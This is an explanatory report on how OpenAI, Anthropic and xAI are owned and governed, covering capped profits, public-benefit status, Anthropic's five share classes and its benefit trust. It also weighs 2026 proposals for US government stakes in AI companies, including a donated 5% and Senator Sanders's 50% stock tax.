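# Government Stakes and Public Board Seats in AI Companies with Nonprofit, Capped-Profit or Public-Benefit Structures

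## How OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies are owned and controlled

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence in the United States, and both have legal structures that limit what their shareholders can demand. A charity chooses OpenAI's directors, and a trust with almost no financial interest in Anthropic chooses most of Anthropic's. In 2026 the US government, OpenAI and members of Congress discussed giving the public shares in companies like these, and the proposals ranged from a donated 5% to a compulsory 50% with seats on the board. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced one of them, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (the Sanders bill), on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. Whether a public stake in these companies would be useful depends on which rights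 came with it, because the companies already limit their owners' power and separate rights that owners usually hold together.

### Money, votes and seats

An equity stake is ownership of part of a company through its shares. In the simplest companies, every share carries both economic and voting rights. Economic rights give the shareholder a claim on dividends, on the proceeds if someone buys the company, and on growth in its value. Voting rights let the shareholder vote to elect the board of directors and to approve major decisions such as a merger. The board, rather than the shareholders, appoints the chief executive and oversees the company. Each director owes the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care.

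Suppose a company has 100 shares, one vote per share, and five directors. The founder owns 60 shares, an investor owns 20 and the staff own 20. If each board seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, the founder can fill all five seats and the investor none. The company then sells 25 new shares to a supplier to raise cash. There are now 125 shares, so the investor's stake falls from 20% to 16%. This fall in existing owners' percentages is called dilution. It doesn't necessarily make the investor poorer, because the company now has the supplier's money, and 16% of the richer company may be worth more than 20% of the old one.

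Whether the investor has also lost voting power depends on the class of shares the supplier bought, because a company can give each class different rights. If the supplier's 25 shares carry no votes, the investor has 16% of the economic rights but still casts 20 votes out of 100, and the founder has 48% of the economic rights and 60% of the votes. The company could then issue one more share that carries no claim on the company's money but lets its holder pick three of the five directors, and so control the board. Lawyers call a share a golden share if its vetoes or appointment rights are out of proportion to its economic value. To judge how much power comes with a 20% stake, one therefore needs to know the class of the shares and who elects the board.

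### OpenAI's cap on profits, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to sell. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, to raise money for computing power and staff. OpenAI called this a capped-profit company because investors' returns were limited to a fixed multiple of what they put in, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

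The cap limited only the economic rights of investors in OpenAI LP. The nonprofit's board, which investors did not elect, controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. Since October 2025, investors' returns have no longer been capped, but investors still have no say over the board.

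That month OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, with no cap on shareholders' returns. Fortune (2025) reported that changes in the deal looked critical to OpenAI's ability to keep raising billions of dollars for models and data centers, and that the main obstacle had been nearly a year of negotiation with Microsoft, its largest outside investor. The nonprofit, now renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on everything above the cap, which would have given it most of the proceeds if OpenAI became enormously successful. In exchange it received ordinary shares, which give it a part of any success, and a warrant (a right to further shares) that pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

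### Nonprofit control at OpenAI today

OpenAI published the resulting split when it completed the deal. The Foundation held 26%, and OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, then valued at about $135 billion. Current and former employees and other outside investors held the remaining 47%, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft's figure is on an "as-converted diluted" basis, which counts every instrument that could become a share as if it already had. OpenAI's latest funding rounds had also diluted Microsoft's stake, which would otherwise have been 32.5%. Sales of new shares after October 2025 may have changed the split again, although Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, still gave the Foundation 26% in November 2026, citing OpenAI's own description of its structure.

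In the 100-share company above, a holder with 26% would elect no directors. The Foundation, however, appoints and removes every director of OpenAI Group, a right that OpenAI also confirmed in its agreement with California's attorney general. When a charity can appoint and remove a company's directors in this way, it has nonprofit control. This right does not depend on the size of the Foundation's shareholding, and Microsoft, which owns slightly more of the company, does not have it.

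It is less clear how much the right would matter in a crisis, and the best evidence comes from before the restructuring. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which it had full legal power to do. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman returned, and most of the directors behind the firing left the board. The employees and investors had no vote, but they could threaten to leave or withhold money, and that was enough to reverse the decision.

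Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise, which is a less obvious weakness of the present arrangement. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the nonprofit better than earlier plans that would have left it mainly making grants. But for directors who sit on both boards, Aprill said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." A few Foundation directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as an observer.

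### What public-benefit status requires

Section 362 of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, defines a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a for-profit corporation intended to produce a public benefit and to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter. The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

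The definition of a public benefit corporation (PBC) covers what directors must weigh, but it does not cap returns or specify who chooses the directors. In a PBC with no other special provisions, shareholders still elect the whole board, and a majority can replace the directors if it dislikes how they balance competing interests. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for adding a trust. It argued that PBC status permits directors to consider the public's interests alongside those of shareholders, but does not make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to act for it. On this view, PBC status protects well-meaning directors from some shareholder complaints, but a separate mechanism is needed to keep them on the board.

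### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic gave most of its board seats to a body that does not hold the company's ordinary shares. It was a private company when it set up this arrangement but is now listed. It priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, with trading due to start on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed on 20 November, and by then it covered 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026).

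The terms appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October. The company has five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Economic rights | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Full | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
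| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters only |

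Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of them through its Class T share, although one of the four choices needs an additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, but the founders' single Class F share outvotes everyone else combined, so ordinary shareholders cannot decide the result. Anthropic warned buyers in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

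A holder of a fraction *a* of all Class A shares casts 0.499 × *a* of the general vote, so a holder of a tenth of the class casts 4.99%. New Class A shares dilute that holder but do not change the founders' 50.1%. But if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, it generally follows the split among Class A holders, so the ordinary shareholders decide that question.

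Amazon and Google hold large stakes in Anthropic, but all of their stock is Class N, which has no general vote. Zinner puts Amazon at 14.6% of the company's stock and Google at 13.4% after the offering, or 28% together, before counting the extra shares that the underwriters sold. Google and six other technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, also bought about $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the IPO. Several of these investors have other means of influence because they supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, under contracts that govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner adds that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so a new owner would gain votes, though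 only within the 49.9%.

Before the IPO, outside investors had their own board seat. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous loops (2026) reviewed the company's charter as of early October. Common shareholders elected two directors, the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of voting preferred stock, the class that venture investors usually buy, elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the remaining four seats. With the listing, the preferred holders' seat became subject to the general vote, in which the founders have a majority.

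### The trust, and who can overrule it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, four of which were filled in late October 2026. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice of an appointment to the nominating committee of Anthropic's board, on which Daniela Amodei sits.

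The trustees exercise power through the directors they pick. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic, in its S-1, denied the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the trustees object to the release of a model, they can give advice and replace directors who ignore it, but they cannot stop the release themselves.

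The trust's right to a board majority does not guarantee that it has one. In early October, one of its four seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

Anthropic always meant it to be possible to change or remove the trust against the trustees' will, but whether anyone can do so is harder to establish. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company's outside lawyers described a supermajority of stockholders as a check on the trustees, with a threshold that would rise over time. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later examined the charter and its past versions, which gave voting thresholds for changing the trust's powers. It treated the absence of anything worse as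 mildly good news but still raised the concern that investors could disable the trust. By October 2026 the charter had changed, and loops found no clause in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required supermajorities of several classes and the trust's own consent. Any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

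Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably vote through Class E, the only class that exists to give staff a vote. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported plans for an employee class that would break ties on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the check on the trustees has moved from investors to employees. The Class F share also supports this view, since nobody can assemble even a bare majority of the general vote without the founders, let alone a supermajority.

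Observers disagree about how much to rely on the trust. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance and also "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which may have preserved the mission or compromised the trust's independence. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety in particular. The trustees' backgrounds give this some support, since their experience is mostly in health, economics, physics and national security.

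The founders' Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, while the Class T share has no expiry date. Once Class F is gone, ordinary shareholders would decide the three general seats for the first time, but slowly. Reuters reporters Jeffrey Dastin and Ross Kerber explain in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. Companies once widely used this design against hostile takeovers. A buyer of every Class A share on the market could need up to three years to fill the three seats, and would still face the trust's four directors.

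### xAI, and whether anyone still caps returns

Elon Musk set up xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for straying from its charitable mission. xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). SpaceX is an ordinary for-profit company that went public in June 2026, so investors who want a stake in xAI have to buy SpaceX shares.

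No major developer still caps its investors' returns. OpenAI removed its cap in 2025, and Anthropic's Class A and Class N shares carry full economic rights. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta are conventional listed corporations whose founders hold shares with extra votes, and no charity or trust has a right to appoint directors at either company.

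## Ways a government could obtain shares in an AI company

A government that wants shares in OpenAI or Anthropic must get the company to issue new ones or acquire existing ones from their owners. American officials, companies and legislators have tried or proposed four ways of doing this. A company can give shares away voluntarily, sell them for public money, hand them over in exchange for a permit, or be made to pay them as a tax whether or not it agrees.

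| Route | What the government gives | What it receives | Who must agree | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Nothing, at least formally | Whatever the company offers (5% in OpenAI's proposal) | The company's board, any owner who donates shares, and probably Congress | Rivals refuse to match it, or no agency has authority to accept it |
| Exchange for public money | Grants, investment or guaranteed custom | Usually a minority stake (9.9% at Intel) | The company and the agency that holds the money | The company does not need the money, or the stake costs too much |
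| Condition of a permit | Permission that it could withhold or delay | Whatever the company would sooner give up than wait | The company, under pressure | The company waits or sues, or the government cannot afford to carry out its threat |
| Tax paid in shares | Nothing | 50% of every class of share under the Sanders bill | Congress and the president | Congress rejects the tax, or a court strikes it down |

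### A gift from the company

Sam Altman pitched the idea to President Donald Trump in early 2025 and has occasionally raised it with senior officials since, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which first reported the talks in June 2026. OpenAI had published a milder version that April. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, its policy paper, recommended a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no investments. The paper did not commit OpenAI to giving up any of its own shares, and left policymakers and AI companies to decide together where the fund's first assets would come from.

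In the private talks, the companies were to supply those assets by voluntarily giving up shares. The government could then spend the returns on a public benefit, perhaps a dividend for every American household. But NOTUS' sources also said the legal mechanism was unclear, and several warned that the deal might never be reached.

Trump made the idea public on 5 June 2026, telling reporters aboard Air Force One that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public." Sanders had proposed a 50% tax payable in stock that week, and Altman had been on Capitol Hill to see Sanders and the leaders of both parties. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that supporters in the industry had far smaller stakes in mind, between 1% and 5%. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) interpreted Trump's remarks as largely endorsing Sanders's reasoning, though Trump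 did not adopt the 50% figure.

Trump said that all the major AI companies would attend a White House meeting the following week about government equity, but nobody had scheduled one and some of the companies did not know what he was talking about, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). One of the newspaper's sources guessed that Trump had talked to a single executive, and several thought it was Altman. A former White House aide nevertheless described the remarks as an opening move by a president who often announces things before arranging them.

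*Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored putting the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. If the shares went into millions of personal accounts, the government might not remain a shareholder, and it would be unclear who would vote the shares. Officials had made no decision by 17 June, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had already responded coldly.

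The 5% figure comes from a Financial Times report of 2 July. Altman had proposed that every leading American AI developer contribute 5% of its equity to a shared vehicle modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* calculated that OpenAI's contribution would have been worth roughly $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation it set in March. The government would have paid no cash for it. The Decoder reported that the talks were still "conceptual" after more than a year.

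The plan was said to extend to Anthropic, Google and Meta, but Anthropic seems to have taken no part. Within hours of the report, a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had never discussed a stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* points out that this denial rests on one unnamed person, but NOTUS and the Washington Examiner had each heard the same thing in June, and no outlet has reported the contrary. Anthropic had been more open to the principle, discussing sovereign wealth funds and capital accounts for citizens in a policy paper it published in June.

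By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced an agreement. The talks may have lapsed after July or continued in private.

To give the government a stake in OpenAI, the company's board could issue new shares, or an existing owner could donate some. A 5% stake made up of new shares would require issuing about 5.3 for every 100 that exist, because 5.3 is 5% of 105.3. Under Delaware law, a board can issue shares that the charter already authorizes, but it needs a shareholder vote to raise the authorized number. In practice, the OpenAI Foundation would have to accept the plan, since it can remove any director, and charity law may restrict what it can agree to. A deal would probably also need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*.

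Altman understandably wants rivals to match the gift. If one company gives away 5% on its own, its investors and staff are left with 5% less, and they may see that they would have more at a competitor. If every company gives 5%, competitors no longer have that advantage. But this makes the plan depend on companies that have shown no interest in it, and for Alphabet and Meta it is unclear what the 5% would be a share of. Investors can own Google DeepMind only through Alphabet, so a 5% gift would include 5% of Google's search and advertising business.

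People also disagree about whether this would be a gift. Altman says shares are the best way to spread the profits from AI. Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, suspects a different motive. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast discussion with Patterson, he argued that OpenAI wants to signal to the market that the government is on its side and will steer contracts its way. He had Intel in mind as a precedent. After the government became Intel's largest shareholder, Lutnick reportedly telephoned other technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to ask them to consider Intel when they needed chips. A company that expected this kind of help might think it worth giving up 5% of its shares, though there's no evidence that anyone promised such help to OpenAI.

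### Shares in exchange for public money

The US government has much more experience of buying shares. In the financial crisis of 2008, it put money into failing companies and came to own about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors. Congress approved those rescues, and the government had sold its shares in both companies by about 2013. In a smaller rescue in 1980, it received warrants for helping Chrysler and later made a profit on them.

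No comparable emergency prompted the current purchases. In January 2026, Rumage's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* put the total at more than $10 billion. By that summer, the Council on Foreign Relations was tracking thirty announced deals worth $26.7 billion, seventeen of them by the Department of Commerce. Neither figure is official, because no agency publishes a full list. Fortune (2026) found that some deals were signed agreements, while others were closer to term sheets, which are outlines that the parties have yet to turn into contracts.

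The largest of these deals was with Intel. The CHIPS Act of 2022 had set aside about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry, and the Biden administration awarded part of this to Intel as grants. On 22 August 2025, Intel announced that the Trump administration would take shares in return for money the government had not yet paid out. The government bought 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, for about $8.9 billion. It paid $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. Of the $8.9 billion, $5.7 billion was unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military.

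The government got little power over Intel in return. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel comes to own less than 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant discourages Intel from selling the factories, since a sale would dilute its other shareholders.

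On paper this was a poor deal for Intel, which gave up a tenth of the company for money that the previous administration had awarded without asking for any shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes this as a common pattern in the administration's deals. In return, Intel's payments became certain, and the government dropped its rights to claw back earlier grants and to share in profits from the projects they funded. Intel was also under pressure, because two weeks earlier Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive resign. The deal appealed to the government because it did not have to ask Congress for new money, though plaintiffs in a lawsuit now argue that it needed Congress's permission to become a part-owner.

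The Department of Defense's deal with MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, included much more than cash. Rare earths go into the magnets in electric motors, missiles and aircraft, and China dominates their processing. In July 2025 the department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, convertible into ordinary shares. Together with a warrant, this came to about 15% of the company. The department also guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, and promised to ensure buyers for the entire output of a planned magnet factory. The shares were almost a by-product of an effort to keep the mine in business whatever Chinese producers charged. The Council on Foreign Relations credits China's restrictions on rare-earth exports in April and October of that year with speeding up American investment in minerals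 companies generally.

The quantum-computing deals of May 2026 are the closest of the three to AI, and the least settled. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced $2.013 billion in grants to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies in return for shares. GlobalFoundries was to give the government a stake of only about 1%. Fortune singled out these nine deals as resembling term sheets.

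Jonathan Hillman, who maintains the Council's tracker, uses two tests to defend most of these purchases. The technology should matter strategically, and private investors should be unwilling to put in enough money. Hillman thinks quantum computing passes both, because nobody knows when it will work and an adversary that succeeded first could break much of today's encryption. Mallaby doubted that it passes the second, and pointed out to Hillman that Alphabet spends almost a billion dollars a year on its quantum laboratory.

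OpenAI and Anthropic have a much harder time meeting that second test, because investors have put more money into them than into almost any other private companies in history. Rebecca Patterson, Mallaby's co-host, said that OpenAI has plenty of access to capital. Mallaby thinks OpenAI's position is weaker than it looks, because it loses money and, by his estimate, had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last funding round. If Patterson is right, the government has no obvious way to buy in on good terms, because others already supply the capital it would offer. On Mallaby's view, a deal like Intel's could become realistic in a bad year for AI investment, but the government would then be buying into a company that private investors had lost confidence in.

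The price is a problem in either case. The $8.9 billion that bought 9.9% of Intel would have bought about 1% of OpenAI at its March valuation. Buying a 5% stake through newly issued shares would have cost around $45 billion, well over one and a half times the value of all thirty deals in the Council's tracker. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also told Mueller that high valuations make AI stakes expensive. The administration used leftover grants to pay for its Intel stake, and it would be hard to fund an AI stake the same way.

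Since Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, any agency with the money and legal authority could also buy Class A shares at the market price, without asking Anthropic or anyone connected with it. The agency would have the same rights as any other Class A holder, which are mostly economic because the founders hold 50.1% of the vote.

### Shares as the price of a permit

Governments can also offer permission instead of money, as the US government did in two 2025 deals. In June, the Trump administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel on condition that the government received a golden share. Two months later, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, and received export licenses.

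The bargaining works because delay costs the company money and does little harm to the official who imposes it. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion has a new model ready and expects a six-month hold to cost it $30 billion in sales and customers lost to rivals. It would do better to hand over shares worth up to $30 billion, or 3.75% of the company, than to wait. That limit depends on what the company fears losing, not on how dangerous the model is or what the government has contributed. An agency that can hold up releases can also bargain repeatedly, because an AI developer releases new models several times a year, whereas a merger needs approval only once.

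By the summer of 2026 the administration had this kind of leverage over both leading developers. On 12 June it imposed export controls, which restrict what American companies may provide to foreigners, on Anthropic's two most advanced models. Trump put Lutnick in charge of the matter while Lutnick was also helping to design a public stake in companies like Anthropic. Mueller suggested that the controls could become a step toward public ownership if Trump chose "the stick over the carrot." Washington also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. The report of the 5% offer appeared days later, while the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models widely.

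The timing suggests, but does not show, that OpenAI was offering shares in exchange for a release, since Altman had first made the proposal more than a year before anyone held up GPT-5.6. Anthropic's case is better evidence, and it suggests that the government was not trading releases for shares. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) dates the return of Anthropic's models to 1 July, and a source told Reuters the next day that Anthropic and the administration had never discussed equity. If that source was right, the government used its strongest form of pressure on an AI company without asking for shares.

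A threat to withhold a permit is also less convincing when carrying it out would hurt the government. Trump has said repeatedly that the United States leads China in AI and must stay ahead, and every month that an American model stays off the market makes staying ahead a little harder. A company that believes the government will have to relent can wait. It can also go to court, but it may hesitate if it depends on the same officials for its next release, and perhaps for federal contracts. The former aide told the Washington Examiner that AI executives know they have "got to play ball or he can just turn off the money."

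### A tax paid in shares

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would obtain shares through taxation rather than negotiation. Large AI companies would pay the tax in their own stock, giving the Treasury 50% of each one. A company like OpenAI could issue shares to pay the tax even while losing money. An ordinary tax on its profits would raise nothing for now, and a cash tax on its value would force it to borrow or sell assets.

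The tax would apply to a corporation or partnership whose AI businesses together take in more than $200 million a year. Companies under common control would count as one, so a group could not avoid the tax by splitting its sales among subsidiaries. The bill covers four kinds of business: AI data centers, the chips and other equipment that go into them, "advanced robotics," and AI services. A company provides AI services if it develops, distributes or sells a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improved. The European Union uses the same number to identify general-purpose models that it presumes carry systemic risk.

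The computing threshold applies only to AI services, so the bill covers many companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic, which have been the focus of debate. A chipmaker such as Nvidia would owe the tax even if it had never trained a model. A company that rents out data centers would also owe it if its AI receipts were above $200 million.

#### Counting the shares

The company would have to pay entirely in newly issued shares. In the previous section's example, the founder owns 60 of the company's 100 shares, and an investor and the staff own 20 each. To give the Treasury half the company, it would have to issue 100 new shares, because issuing 50 would give the Treasury only 50 out of 150, or a third. The founder would still have 60 shares, but they would be 30% of the company instead of 60%, and the investor and the staff would each fall from 20% to 10%. In general, a company with *N* old shares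 must issue *fN*/(1 − *f*) new ones to give the government a fraction *f* of the total. With 100 old shares, a 5% stake requires about 5.3 new ones.

A company that underpaid would face a penalty calculated as if the rate were 60%, which means issuing 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

The 50% would also apply to future share issues, so whenever the company issued more shares, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. Suppose the company above, now with 200 shares, sells 20 to a new investor. It must also give the Treasury 20, which brings the total to 240 and leaves the new investor with 8.3%. Without the tax on new issues, the same 20 shares would have been 9.1%. An investor who expects this dilution will pay less per share, so the company will have to issue more shares to raise the same amount.

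Shares given to employees also trigger the tax, including those given under awards made before the law. So would any shares the OpenAI Foundation received under its warrant. Buybacks would not reduce what a company owes.

#### Overriding the charter

Ordinarily, a company could refuse to issue shares to the government, or would at least need to ask its shareholders first. The Sanders bill would override any limit in a company's charter on the number of shares, and any requirement for approval to issue them. It would also require that the Treasury receive the same proportion of each class of shares, which would prevent a company from giving it only non-voting shares.

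At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's Class T and the founders' Class F each consist of a single share. To give the Treasury half of each class, as the bill requires, Anthropic would have to issue a second share of each, and neither the trust nor the founders could prevent it. The bill does not explain how two equal holders of a class would settle a disagreement. An independent commission would manage and vote the Treasury's shares.

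#### Separating AI from other businesses

Another part of the bill has received less attention than the 50% tax but might be more disruptive for many companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would require every company covered by the tax to separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days. The AI company could then not run, own shares in or lend to any other kind of business. It also could not share directors or officers with a company outside AI or enter a joint venture with one, and no entity engaged in another business could hold it. The tax would apply only to the separated AI company.

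Sanders presumably included this so that the public would own half of Google's AI business without also owning half of its advertising business. But Alphabet would have to carve out Google DeepMind and its AI data centers in three months, and SpaceX would have to part with xAI. Large companies usually take a year or more to complete a voluntary spin-off.

The bill's rule about who may hold an AI company would stop Amazon and Google, as they are now organized, from keeping their Anthropic shares, and Microsoft from keeping its roughly 27% of OpenAI, because all three do many things besides AI. A literal reading would also exclude banks and insurers, since they are "engaged in" another business. It might even exclude the OpenAI Foundation, if a court decided that a charity's other work counts as a business. Reading "held" as "controlled" would avoid most of these problems, but the bill does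 not define "held."

If a company missed the deadline, the tax would apply anyway. It also could not easily avoid the tax by moving its headquarters abroad. The bill would still treat an AI company as American after a foreign company acquired it if the AI company's former shareholders owned more than half of the new group, or if the group's managers and a significant part of its business were still in the United States. There is an exception for groups with substantial operations in the foreign country.

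#### The bill in Congress

The bill has not become law. The text Sanders released still has blanks for the bill number and committee name. The bill would have to pass the Senate and the House of Representatives and then get Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

Sanders's bill has poor prospects. Mueller described Congress as largely skeptical of a one-time tax, and Republican senators were wary even of the voluntary version. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called government stakes in AI companies a "head-scratcher," and John Kennedy of Louisiana said of the companies' leaders, "I trust them like I trust the rest-stop bathroom." Sanders has some support on the right outside Congress. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told NOTUS that the government should refuse the companies' "tip money" and take half. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3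 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

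## What a public stake would be worth and who would pay for it

### The price of 5%

The 5% of OpenAI that Altman proposed giving the public was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported since then, it would be worth $62.5 billion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that investors wired the company $11 billion at that valuation on 6 November, and Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives the same figure.

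Anthropic is worth even more. Its shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At that price, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion and a 5% stake was worth $87.5 billion. But the same stake was worth about $75 billion at the price Anthropic had set the night before, and about $100 billion shortly before noon on the first day.

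The United States has about 340 million people, so 5% of OpenAI comes to $184 per person. Adding 5% of Anthropic raises that to $441. If a fund kept both stakes and paid out 5% of their value every year, each person would get about $22 annually.

The government might also struggle to sell at these prices. A private company's valuation is usually the price of its newest shares times its total number of shares. Investors in the newest shares often get protections that ordinary shares lack, such as being first in line for repayment. Anthropic's stock has a market price, but $87.5 billion of it is more than the roughly $81 billion offered before the first day of trading in its IPO, the largest in history. The government would have to sell slowly or accept a lower price.

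The government pays nothing for a donated stake, so it has no investment to lose. Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer," citing internal OpenAI projections of $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029. This concern is fair for a stake the government buys but much weaker for a donated one, unless the government later feels obliged to rescue a company it partly owns.

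### Who gives up what

If OpenAI issued new shares to give the government 5%, every existing holder would keep 95% of its old percentage. A holder with a fraction *s* of the company ends up with *s*(1 − *f*) when the government receives a fraction *f*. The table applies this formula to the ownership split OpenAI published in October 2025, at the November 2026 valuation. It assumes the company's total value would not change.

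| Holder | Before | After a 5% issue | After a 50% issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% ($325 billion) | 24.7% ($308.8 billion) | 13% ($162.5 billion) |
| Microsoft | 27% ($337.5 billion) | 25.65% ($320.6 billion) | 13.5% ($168.8 billion) |
| Employees and other investors | 47% ($587.5 billion) | 44.65% ($558.1 billion) | 23.5% ($293.8 billion) |
| Government | 0 | 5% ($62.5 billion) | 50% ($625 billion) |

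The Foundation would supply $16.3 billion of the government's $62.5 billion, so about a quarter of the public's gain would come from a charity that already has to use its money for the public. Under a 50% issue, the Foundation would lose $162.5 billion.

Whether that part of the transfer leaves the public better off depends on who would spend the money better and who counts as the public. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, and when it restructured, it announced that the Foundation would initially commit $25 billion to health and protection against the risks of AI. A cure funded by the Foundation could help patients anywhere, whereas a dividend from an American fund would go to Americans. Still, a household that needs money this year might reasonably prefer a check to medical research. Voters can also remove a government that spends badly, but nobody outside the Foundation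 elects its directors.

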